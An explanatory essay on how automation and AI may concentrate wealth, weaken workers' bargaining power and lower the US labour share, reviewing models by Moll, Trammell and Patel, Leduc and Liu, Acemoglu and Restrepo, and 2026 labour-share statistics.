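Ownership can concentrate even if everyone has the same saving habits and earns the same return. Moll and colleagues show how this can happen in a model where fortunes grow steadily but can disappear at random.

Each year, every household has a probability p of running through its entire fortune and starting again with only its wages. This stands for many real events, such as a business failure or an heir who spends everything. Between losses, households save. If r is the return on wealth and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, a household's wealth grows at the rate

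g = (r − ρ) / γ

Here wealth includes the present value of future wages, which is W for the whole economy. The number γ measures how much people want their spending to be similar from year to year. When it is high, they spend more of a good return now and reinvest less. (The paper uses the letter σ for this, but here σ always means the elasticity of substitution.)

In the long run the economy's stock of capital, K, settles where new saving replaces what households lose:

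g × (K + W) = p × K

Capital income is r × K and wages are r × W, so K / (K + W) is the net capital share. Substituting for g gives the return gap, the amount by which the return on wealth exceeds the discount rate:

r − ρ = p × γ × α_net

In the standard textbook model nobody loses a fortune, so p is zero and r always comes back to ρ. When machines become more profitable, people save more until the extra profit is gone, so savers eventually supply any amount of capital at the same return. But if households suffer random losses and keep having to rebuild, they will maintain a larger stock of capital only if the return is permanently higher. Automation raises the demand for capital, so it raises the return for good. With p at 4.5% and γ at 2, an increase in the net capital share from 20% to 30% widens the gap between r and ρ from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

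Workers pay for part of that higher return. In one of the paper's examples, automation raises productivity by 2.5% and the return on wealth from 6.5% to 7.2%, but average wages end up about 1% lower. In the textbook model, the return cannot change, so the whole productivity gain eventually goes to labour and wages rise.

The return gap also determines how unequal fortunes become. The chance of going t years without a loss is e^(−pt), and a household that manages it multiplies its starting wealth by e^(gt). It follows that the fraction of households with more than x times their starting wealth is x^(−p/g). This is a Pareto distribution, in which enormous fortunes are rare but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. Economists measure inequality among the richest by g/p, the speed at which fortunes grow relative to the speed at which they vanish. Putting the return gap into that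 ratio gives a very simple result:

tail inequality = α_net

The result does not depend on the loss rate p. If fortunes became safer, people would need less reward for saving, so the return gap would shrink and surviving fortunes would grow more slowly. For a given capital share, safer fortunes would keep the same families rich for longer without increasing how much the rich own.

In an exact Pareto distribution with tail inequality T, the top fraction q of people receives q^(1 − T) of the total. Small changes in T have large effects:

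| Tail inequality | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.54 | 12% | 4% |
| 0.65 | 20% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 63% | 50% |

The first row shows that the simple version predicts too little inequality. With a US net capital share of around 0.2, it would give the top 1% just 2.5% of income. Measured tail inequality is about 0.7.

### What the model implies for the United States

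Moll and colleagues add risk to their model to bring it closer to the data. Only 6.6% of households can now invest in businesses, and their returns vary from year to year. Everyone else holds safe bonds. Investors who have a run of good years build far larger fortunes than steady growth could produce. They set the amount of risk so that the model matches US tail inequality in 1980, which was 0.54. Then they automate routine jobs in the model to raise the capital share from 34.5% to 42.8%, the same increase that occurred between 1980 and 2014.

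Tail inequality rises from 0.54 to 0.65. In an exact Pareto distribution, this raises the top 1%'s share from about 12% to about 20%. The increase is about 75% of the measured US rise according to the paper's introduction, and roughly 70% according to a later passage. Households below the middle lose 5–10% of their income, while those in the top 0.1% gain 55%. Nearly all the extra inequality at the top comes from investors' wealth growing faster, and a little comes from investors putting more of it into risky assets.

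The 75% figure depends on the paper's stated assumption that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share. The paper's equations imply that higher profit margins or lower capital taxes would have made the top just as unequal if they had raised owners' after-tax share by the same amount. The calculation is therefore good evidence that a modest rise in the capital share can greatly increase inequality, but it cannot show how much of the rise was due to automation.

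Moll and colleagues also compare two long-run steady states. Fortunes in their model take far longer to build up than the three decades in which American inequality rose, a problem they acknowledge. They suggest that lasting differences in returns, of the kind Fagereng's team measured, could speed up the process.

In the data, high earners' wages contributed more to the rise in top incomes than the model predicts. Capital accounts for 30% to 70% of income growth at the very top, depending on the data set.

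It is hard to measure whether returns have risen, as the theory predicts, because returns on different assets have moved in opposite directions. The safe interest rate fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, while returns to business capital rose by 1–2 points from 1970 to 2020. The rich hold more of their wealth in businesses than in bonds. They also borrow about 30 cents for each dollar of their own that they invest, so lower interest rates help them. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5–2 points since the 1980s.

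In a growing economy, a fortune gets further ahead of other people's incomes only if it grows faster than they do, so the return gap becomes r − ρ − γ × growth. By this measure, the gap has risen by 1.5–3.5 percentage points. It rose more than returns did because economic growth slowed, which is not usually attributed to automation.

### Piketty's spiral, past and future

If people do not discount the future and γ is 1, the return gap is the return minus the growth rate, the "r − g" that Piketty made famous. He argued that when r is well above g, owners who reinvest their returns keep getting richer relative to people who live on wages, until a war, a tax or an heir's overspending reduces their fortunes.

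Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When owners accumulate hammers faster than the number of workers grows, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners double their output of water from 10 units to 20 and the price falls from $10 to $4, their combined income drops from $100 to $80, and everyone who buys water gains. Each owner still has a reason to dig, since one new oasis barely affects the price. In the same way, saving by the rich used to limit inequality, because it lowered the return on their capital and raised wages.

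In this case σ is below 1, and the evidence for it is broad. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, as one would expect if labour was the scarce input. Piketty's contrary evidence is that Britain and France had both relatively little capital and a low capital share in the mid-20th century. Heavy regulation of capital at the time or the way he counted housing could explain that.

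Under full automation, robots can use the hammers, so adding another robot no longer makes human labor more valuable or other robots much less valuable. Without that correction, capital's share of income heads toward 100%, and inequality then depends on how fortunes grow. If everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, income inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising until a few owners had nearly everything.

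The formula from *Uneven Growth* leads to a similar conclusion. It sets tail inequality equal to the net capital share, so a capital share of 90% would give the top 1% about 63% of income, and the figure approaches 100% as labour's share disappears. These changes are far larger than those Moll and colleagues used the formula to study. Still, the two arguments rest on different assumptions, since Trammell and Patel need some families to save more or invest better than others, while Moll and colleagues need only luck.

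### What the forecast takes for granted

Even with full automation, a few families would end up with nearly everything only if several other conditions held. The first is that some families keep saving more than others, because one generation of heavy saving is not enough. Faster growth would shorten the time needed for their wealth to pull ahead. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and the first reinvests 90% of its returns while the second reinvests 70%. If both earn 5% a year, the first will be about 33% richer than the second after 30 years. If full automation pushed returns to 30%, the first would be more than four times as rich after the same period.

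While labour is still scarce, heavy saving by the rich can also slow the spiral by holding down the return on capital. *Uneven Growth* cites work by the economist Ludwig Straub in which people with high lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of that income. Automation then moves income towards people who save more, which increases the supply of capital and holds down its return. This effect depends on diminishing returns to extra capital, so it gives little reassurance about an economy where returns no longer diminish.

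Heirs also weaken the case that wealth will concentrate, because they can divide a fortune or spend it. A fortune that grows one percentage point a year faster than the economy becomes about 35% larger relative to the economy in 30 years. Dividing it between two heirs more than cancels that gain, unless they marry people as rich as themselves. Trammell and Patel accept that periodic splurges have limited family fortunes in the past. They expect the rich to use trusts to stop descendants from spending the money, and perhaps AI systems that carry out a fixed plan.

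Elsewhere in the essay, though, they argue that people care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and that around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. If so, most rich families may never restrict how their descendants use the money. Their argument still holds, because only a few families need to do so. Those few would eventually own most of the wealth, though this could take a long time if they start with a small share.

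Competition from new fortunes has also limited old ones. Zwick reminded Osmonbekov that some of today's biggest companies rose from obscurity and made their owners richer than families who were ahead of them ten years ago. Trammell and Patel reply that this turnover depends on human founders, who receive part of a new firm's value in return for their ideas and effort. Once AI systems found the companies, that part goes to whoever owns the systems. This reply is persuasive if automation is complete, but less so for the years before, when cheap AI might make it easier than ever for a person with a good idea to start a company.

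A reader's comment below the essay suggests that today's rich might not keep up either. A rapid transition would create new kinds of assets that AI systems would understand better than human investors do, so ownership might pass from people to the AIs. That would require AIs to be able to own assets, or at least to control them on their own behalf, but the comment is a fair challenge to the idea that the present owners' heirs are bound to win.

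The forecast also assumes that governments do little. Trammell and Patel first presented a progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. After the economist Tom Holden objected, they added that taxes on consumption could also equalise what people have left after tax, though these would not necessarily spread ownership.

### Will AI companies earn monopoly profits?

Everything so far could happen even if firms compete fiercely. Owners would gain still more if a few AI companies could charge well above their costs for many years. In the extended model of Moll and colleagues, such profits count toward capital's share and affect top fortunes in the same way as automation. Suppose capital receives 35% of income under competition. If firms then raise prices to 10% above cost but add no machines, the owners' share rises to about 41%.

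In his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr sets out the reasoning in Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). AI development needs large amounts of data and computing power, and the companies with the most of both can build much more capable systems. This gives big firms an advantage over small ones, as in earlier high-tech industries. A newer advantage is that a company can use its best model to help develop the next. A small lead could therefore grow, and a rival might never catch up.

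These are reasons to expect few developers, but not necessarily lasting monopoly profits. Two or three companies with similar products can still drive prices down to cost, especially if customers can switch easily. Barr describes a possible future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that start-ups and small businesses can use. In November 2026 he said that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). This view has some historical support. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded the goods carried by rail, not to railway owners.

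The strongest argument on the other side is that AI, unlike railways, can be used to design better versions of itself. Whether this leads to monopoly depends on how fast rivals can copy an advance. If they need a few months, the leader earns high profits briefly and then needs a new model to earn them again. If the leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it, the profits could last.

Cheap AI would not spread ownership either. Barr himself says that competition alone would not reduce inequality. When AI companies cut their prices, their customers gain, but many of those customers are companies with their own shareholders. The top 1% of American households own about 51% of all household-owned shares and funds, while the bottom half own about 1%. At those proportions, if companies paid household shareholders an extra $100 in profit, about $51 would go to the top 1% and about $1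 to the bottom half.

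## Does automation weaken workers' bargaining power?

Higher profits for shareholders can come from charging customers more or paying workers less. How much workers lose depends partly on their bargaining power, which is their ability to get more than the least they would accept. In a perfectly competitive labour market they have none, because every employer pays the going wage and hires someone else if a worker asks for more.

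Real jobs often pay above that minimum, and economists call the excess a rent. Finding and training a replacement takes time and money, so someone already in the job can hold out for more. Unions and licensing rules also keep pay up, and some employers pay extra so that workers have something to lose if they slack off or quit. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* cites a large body of evidence that pay depends partly on which firm a person works for, which would not happen if each skill had a single market wage.

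### A machine that nobody buys

Suppose a job yields 60 for the employer and the worker's best alternative is worth 20 to her. Any wage between 20 and 60 leaves both better off than no deal. If they split the difference of 40 evenly, each gains 20 and the wage is 40.

Now suppose a machine could do the job for 30. If the talks fail, the employer can buy it and earn a profit of 30. Hiring the worker yields 60, which is only 10 more than the 50 the two sides could get separately. Half of that gain is 5, so the wage falls to 25. The employer hires her at that wage and doesn't buy the machine.

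Write a for the worker's alternative, m for the cost of the machine and β for the worker's share of the gain. As long as the machine costs more than a and less than the job yields, the wage is:

wage = a + β × (m − a)

The wage no longer depends on how much the job yields. If business booms and the yield rises to 120, the wage stays at 25, whereas without the machine it would have risen to 70. Automation elsewhere can also lower the wage, because displaced people compete for the other jobs the worker could take. If her alternative drops from 20 to 10, her wage drops from 25 to 20.

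This rule may exaggerate the effect of expensive machines. An employer who pays a worker 40 makes 20, but would make only 10 with a machine that costs 50, so the worker could ignore a threat to replace her. In some theories of bargaining, a fallback changes the deal only if one side would do better by taking it than by accepting the deal.

| Cost of the machine | Wage if the two sides split the gain | Wage if only credible threats count |
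|---|---|---|
| No machine exists | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 35 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

The two theories differ on how early a wage starts to fall, but both predict that it will fall to the lowest the worker will accept once the machine costs no more than employing her.

The premium above that minimum is part of the incentive to work. A worker who earns 40 loses 20 if she is fired, which gives her a good reason to do the job well. At a wage of 25, she loses only 5. She still has to earn a living, but she has much less reason to keep this job.

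Lower pay also protects jobs, because it shrinks the saving from automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* accepts this but finds that it does little for total spending, because if wages fall close to the cost of AI, the people who keep their jobs spend less.

### The threat over the business cycle

In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2023) model the threat of automation in the US labour market. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns what automating it would cost. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys the equipment; otherwise it advertises for a worker. If it doesn't reach a deal with an applicant, it can leave the job open and perhaps automate it later. Workers always get half of the gain from a hire, so the threat lowers their pay only by improving the firm's alternative to hiring them.

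Automation becomes more attractive to firms in a boom, so the threat of automation is greatest when low unemployment would otherwise push wages up. Wages therefore lag behind productivity, and firms hire more than they would if labour were getting more expensive.

Leduc and Liu fit the model to quarterly US data from 1985 to 2018, then rerun it with the chance of automation held constant. In the rerun, the number of vacancies per unemployed person varies 31% less, and its variation relative to that of wages is 36% smaller. By this estimate, the threat of automation explains a good part of why US hiring swings so much while wages move so little.

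In the same model, cheaper automation reduces unemployment. A vacancy is worth more to a firm that can either hire a worker or automate the job, so firms create more vacancies. Workers end up with a smaller share of output but more jobs, so weak bargaining power does not necessarily come with mass unemployment.

One of the estimates looks high. It implies that a firm has a nearly 10% chance of automating an unfilled job each quarter, or about 38% a year. Leduc and Liu compare this with a survey in which 30% of US workers were at firms that use advanced technology to automate tasks. But that 30% would include all the employees of a thousand-person firm with one robot, so it is weak evidence of how often firms automate unfilled jobs.

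They also look for the threat's effects in industry data, assuming that a fall in computer prices threatens workers more where machines could do more of the work. In 15 industries between 2001 and 2019, a 1% increase in their measure of the threat was associated with 0.35% more vacancies. In the 12 industries where they could follow wages from 1985, wages immediately fell by only 0.002%, a result statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. Because wages in the data carry over almost entirely from one quarter to the next, a lasting increase in the threat would eventually lower them by something like 0.1%. Some of that fall could come from equipment that firms actually installed rather than from the threat.

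*Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of Leduc and Liu's paper, argued that the threat of automation helped hold down wages after the Great Recession, when pay grew slowly even as unemployment fell to historic lows. The later version is mainly about labor market fluctuations and does not estimate how much the threat has lowered average pay.

A more direct test compares what workers add to a firm's revenue with what the firm pays them. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) makes this comparison for German manufacturing and finds that workers at the average plant receive 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. Between 1998 and 2018, that gap did not detectably change on average in districts more exposed to industrial robots. The paper does find that employers gained power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions are weaker. Across German manufacturing,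 however, employers' power fell sharply after 2009, which Byambasuren attributes to rising wages and strong collective bargaining.

### When pay cannot bend

In Leduc and Liu's model, the worker keeps the job at a lower wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo study the opposite case, in which the wage is fixed. Suppose two workers could each earn 20 elsewhere. One is paid 20 and the other 27, and a machine could do either job for 25. Employers will automate only the job that pays 27. Society then spends 25 on a machine to replace someone whose time is worth 20 elsewhere, and that worker's pay falls from 27 to 20.

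Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate how automation affected wages in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divide workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. They use each group's 1980 mix of industries and routine jobs to estimate the share of its tasks that automation took over. For every ten percentage points of tasks that a group lost, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to other groups.

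For every ten percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, pay fell by about 16% for the group's lower earners and by 25–30% for those between roughly the 70th and 90th percentiles. If automation had only reduced demand for the group's labour, everyone in it should have lost a similar percentage. The highest earners lost about the same percentage as the lowest, as one would expect if machines could not yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

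Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from this U-shaped pattern that automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' next-best option. The loss of these premiums accounts for a fifth of the relative wage decline in exposed groups, and falling demand for their labour accounts for the rest. Most of the estimated premium remains after accounting for the possibility that the lost jobs paid well because they were dangerous or unpleasant. Adjusting for working conditions with a 1977 survey lowers the estimate from 37% to 28%. In a separate check, they find that exposed groups moved out of industries and occupations that pay more than others for similar workers.

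The loss to the economy is much larger than the loss in pay might suggest. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised US productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that pushing workers out of these jobs cancelled 60–90% of the gain, because they produced less in the jobs they moved to. Displacement can reduce productivity in this way even if nobody chooses to work less.

That estimate depends on the wage staying fixed. In the example, a worker who earns 27 would rather take 24 than lose her job, and her employer would rather pay 24 than buy a machine for 25. If they could make that deal, she would lose part of her premium but no resources would be wasted. A national union contract might prevent the deal, or the employer might need the premium to keep her motivated. The shift of exposed workers into lower-paying lines of work suggests that such deals often fail, though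 it doesn't show how many succeeded.

### Employers with little competition

Some employers can hold pay down because workers have few other employers to choose from, a power economists call monopsony. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Employer concentration suppresses wages for several million U.S. workers* describes several studies that found lower average wages where fewer employers dominate a local labour market. Monopsony gives a firm an extra reason to automate.

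Suppose a plant pays ten people 20 each and has to offer 21 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the new hire costs 21 plus a raise of 1 for each of the other ten, or 31 in total. A machine that does the work for 25 is then cheaper for the plant, even though a person would do it for 21.

In *Monopsony and Automation* (2023), Azar, Chugunova and colleagues test whether robots harm workers more in places where few employers dominate hiring. They compare 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. They estimate each zone's exposure to robots by combining its 1970 mix of industries with the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries. They measure employer concentration in 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

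One more robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 2% on average between 1990 and 2015. The effect was about 60% larger in a zone at the 75th percentile of concentration than in one at the 25th. Hourly wages, measured only to 2007, fell by about 2.5% on average, and the effect was 35% larger in the more concentrated zone.

Robots raised unemployment by about the same amount everywhere, but in the concentrated zones more people left the labour force, meaning that they had no job and were not looking for one. This difference is especially relevant to the idea that automation makes people give up. Azar and colleagues connect it with evidence that displaced workers in those zones have fewer alternatives.

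Their theory does not predict which places should suffer more. If firms everywhere automate as soon as a technology allows it, robots could do more harm in competitive markets. The study also has no data on where firms installed robots within the United States, so the mechanism is a plausible reading of the results that could not be observed directly.

If the mechanism is right, a minimum wage could slow automation in these places, contrary to the usual warning that it speeds automation up. With a legal minimum of 21, the plant in the example would already have to pay its ten workers 21 each, so hiring an eleventh would add only 21 to its wage bill, and the machine would no longer be worth buying.

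### Unions, technology or market power?

The US labour share fell to a new low in early 2026, and Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, calls the figure a barometer of who has the upper hand. The fall is ambiguous evidence about bargaining power, because automation can lower the labour share even in a perfectly competitive market where nobody bargains.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that the main cause of labour's long decline was a loss of worker power. In their account, unions shrank and shareholders pressed managers harder to cut labour costs, so firms kept money they used to share with employees. According to Leduc and Liu's summary of their findings, globalisation and technology also reduced worker power, but by less. Stansbury and Summers estimated that the extra pay workers earn over their next best alternative fell from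 about 12% of the net output of non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s.

A rival explanation is that firms gained power over their customers. Stansbury and Summers reply that such firms would restrict output and hire fewer people. Yet American unemployment could fall further than before without setting off inflation, which makes more sense if workers had lost the power to demand raises.

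That argument is persuasive against market power over customers, but less so against automation. In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat of automation also produces plentiful jobs and sluggish wages, so low unemployment cannot show whether workers lost power to automation or to shareholders. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results make the two causes even harder to separate, since they find that automation itself removed many of the jobs that paid a premium. They attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that contribution to lost premiums. This is strong evidence that technology helped determine which workers lost ground, but it does not show how much of the total loss went to capital.

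The causes also interact. The German results suggest that a strong union can reduce the threat of automation, while the American results suggest that rigid wages can encourage employers to automate. To protect both pay and jobs, a union needs some say over what its employer automates.

If Stansbury and Summers's estimate is about right, weaker bargaining alone could cost American workers as a whole at most about 6% of companies' net output, the value of all their remaining pay premiums. Pay would fall further only if workers' alternatives to their current jobs also got worse, which depends on how much demand for human labor remains.

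### Workers the machines still need

Automation increases some workers' bargaining power. Suppose machines speed up all the work around the job in the first example, raising the job's yield from 60 to 100, but cannot do the job itself. The even split then raises the wage from 40 to 60. Once a machine can do the job for 30, the wage drops to 25, as before. Being essential raises pay only while replacements are scarce, and replacements include displaced workers who retrain for the job.

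Some firms and workers have gained from new technology in the past. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025) cites a study by Philippe Aghion and co-authors in which automation raised firms' employment, sales and profits without significantly changing wages inside them. It also cites work by Gustavo de Souza and Haishi Li, who found that robots reduced low-skilled workers' jobs and pay, while tools that helped such workers raised both by a similar amount.

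In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the price of AI sets the pay of workers it can replace, and workers who complement it gain more in total than those workers lose. They gain less if a single company sells the AI, because that company restricts supply to keep the price up. The seller then gets some of the leverage that a scarce human skill would have brought.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms as teams of people and AI workers. In one simulation, AI becomes steadily more competent, while some people keep an advantage in coordinating others. These coordinators move into teams of AI workers, and firms still want them after other people have lost their jobs. Their wages fall anyway, though they still earn more than they could outside.

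Two American strikes give the optimistic view some support. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts walked out for three days in October 2024 and won a raise of about 62% over six years. They settled the rest of the contract in early 2025, after port employers agreed to protections against automation. Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

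Both groups could halt work that nobody else could quickly restart, and both used some of that leverage to limit what machines may do. This makes sense for people who expect to have less leverage later. Most American employees can't do the same, since only about 6% of those in the private sector belong to a union.

### Governments that no longer need workers

Workers also have leverage over governments, which need their taxes and their skills. L Rudolf L argues that the industrial era aligned the interests of states and their people unusually well. To compete, a state needed educated workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science and business to flourish, whereas a feudal lord could do well ruling illiterate peasants. L Rudolf L expects states to care less about people once AI can do their work.

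Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. Many countries that live off natural resources have poor populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler whose money comes from oil has little to gain from building schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same kind of income. Their argument holds even for jobs people would always prefer a human to do. Parents may want human teachers, but that does not help the teachers if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

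Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument to military strength. He expects capable AI and robots to break the link between a country's population and both its output and its military strength. Elites would then have an incentive to dismantle public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

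The oil comparison is weaker than it first appears. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals earn a government no revenue, and the country has been through decades of war. Norway, with its state-owned oil fund, has escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, as many of the countries developing AI are now.

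Even dictatorships differ in how well they look after their people. Drago and Laine themselves cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries averaged slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over.

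Some researchers doubt that natural resources harm political systems. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods instead of comparing countries at one time. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the resource curse appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI depends on how much of its income reaches governments directly, and on whether voters already control those governments when the money arrives.

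The most obvious gap in the argument is that it leaves out votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in rich countries' budgets, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Drago and Laine do count votes and the threat of revolt as a second reason for the powerful to look after people. A government that no longer needed workers would still have to win elections, unless it could safely stop holding them.

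Carvalho argues that industrial countries built their welfare states largely to head off revolution, which fits Eibl and Hertog's account of oil states. His point about armies matters most here, because every oil state has needed people to serve as its soldiers and police, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with machines would remove a check on rulers that oil revenue left in place. On this view, automating the army and police threatens ordinary people's political leverage more than automating factories and offices does.

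Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States. Those governments still got most of their money by taxing what people earn and spend.

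## What do the figures on the labour share show?

American statistics for the third quarter of 2026 contain two record lows for workers' share of income, 52.7% and 49.6%. Both are correct, but they measure different things, and neither means that the owners of capital received the rest.

### What counts as labour income

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, counts employees' wages, bonuses, tips and benefits as labour income, and profits, interest and rent as capital income. Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and import duties, count as neither. The main difficulty is self-employed income, which combines labour and capital income. An Uber driver, for example, earns money partly for driving and partly for supplying a car, but the tax authority sees only the total.

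Statisticians have two common ways to split that total. They can assume the driver's time is worth what an employed driver earns per hour, and treat the rest as a return on the car. Or they can assume self-employed income divides between labour and capital in the same proportion as income in the rest of the economy. Karabarbounis prefers the second method, because he sees no reason why the technology of a business should change with its legal form.

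The treatment of depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, matters even more. The US accounts that Karabarbounis lists for 2019 give very different labour shares depending on these choices:

| Method, applied to 2019 | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay divided by GDP | 53% |
| Leave out production taxes, count self-employed income as capital income | 57% |
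| Leave out production taxes, split self-employed income like the rest | 62% |
| Leave out production taxes, count self-employed income as labour income | 65% |
| As in the 62% row, but also subtract depreciation | 76% |

The net share (the last row) excludes depreciation, which nobody can spend, so it is the better guide to how much workers and owners have to live on or save. The gross share is the better guide to production, since replacing machines uses up real resources. Software and computers wear out faster than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, depreciation rises and the gross labour share falls, even if workers and owners divide the remaining income as before.

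### Two headlines and a think tank's objection

The 52.7% comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It covers the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy. This leaves out households, farms and government (Mullin, *Three Measures of Labor's Share*, 2019). The Bureau divides self-employed income by the first method, using employees' average hourly pay.

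The 49.6% figure is employees' pay as a share of the whole economy's gross domestic income, which is GDP measured by adding up what everyone earns. It does not count self-employed people's earnings as labour income. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since these records began in 1929.

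News reports often mix up the two measures. Phillips wrote about the Bureau's series under a headline about "national income", and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) called it a share of GDP. A reader who saw 52.8% in September and 49.6% in December could easily think workers had lost three points in three months.

Another common mistake is to assume that whatever workers don't get goes to capital. DiSalvo and York (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, object to this assumption in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*. They find that employees received 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. A little under 17 cents went to after-tax profits, interest and rent, and 6.7 cents to the owners of unincorporated businesses. Depreciation accounted for nearly 17 cents, and taxes on production and company profits for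 9.8 cents.

After DiSalvo and York subtract depreciation and those taxes, employees receive 68.3% of what remains. That share was about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s, so they describe a rise and then a return to roughly the earlier level, not an unprecedented low.

DiSalvo and York's estimate of the level of labour's share is a useful correction, but their finding that the share rose and then fell back to about where it began is less convincing. In the late 1940s the self-employed, many of them farmers, received about 18% of net income, and they now receive about 9%. When a farmer took a factory job, his earnings began to count as employees' pay, but labour as a whole gained nothing. If self-employed income is divided between labour and capital in the same proportions as other income, their own figures put labour's net share at about 84% in the late 1940s, 81% in 2000 and 75%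 today. About two-thirds of this clear decline has come since 2000.

Data on corporations, which have no self-employed income to divide, give better evidence that the labour share rose and then returned to its earlier level. The economist Dean Baker calculates that employees received 67.7% of corporations' net output in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023. Their share rose in the 1960s and 1970s, stayed high until the end of the century and then fell back. So whether the labour share is low by the standards of the 1940s depends on the measure, but on all of these measures it is lower than in 2000.

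### The American record

The Bureau's series has fallen further than most:

| Quarter | Labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The labour share has fallen 13.5 points since 1960, with more than 11 of those points lost since 2000. Because the 1960 figure is the highest in the series, comparisons that start there make the long decline look steadier than it was.

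Part of that fall comes from the way the Bureau treats the self-employed. Suppose a plumber with his own business makes $50 an hour, while employees average $40. The Bureau would count $40 as labour income and $10 as a return on his tools and van. If he later makes $80 an hour and employees' pay stays the same, the Bureau would count half of his income as capital income, although he may simply have become a better plumber. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of self-employed income counted as capital income in this way has risen from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half.

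Correcting for this removes between a third and a half of the series' fall up to the mid-2010s but leaves the rest. Barr reached the same conclusion in his November speech, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He added that the decline sped up after the pandemic and has been particularly steep over the past year.

The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the recent fall with earlier ones. Before 2000, the labour share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion, when workers were scarce. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008 it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. Its path from the start of the pandemic looked more like the older pattern. It rose sharply, declined modestly and then stayed flat, 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level.

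The labour share can also fall without any employer changing how it divides its income. If half of output comes from hospitals that pay 80% of their income to workers and half from factories that pay 50%, the overall share is 65%. If factories grow to two-thirds of output, the overall share drops to 60%. The New York Fed finds that the falls around the last three recessions came almost entirely from changes within industries rather than from such shifts. Karabarbounis finds that the share fell in 16 of 20 American industries between 1987 and 2021, including drops of about 12 points in manufacturing, 14 in wholesale trade and 5 in health care.

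The New York Fed said in June 2026 that there was little evidence that this episode would differ from past ones. The labour share then fell by a full point between the first and third quarters, more than half its fall over the whole period the Fed had studied. Two quarters are weak evidence of a new trend, because the figures fluctuate and the Bureau revises them. In December, for example, the Bureau raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%.

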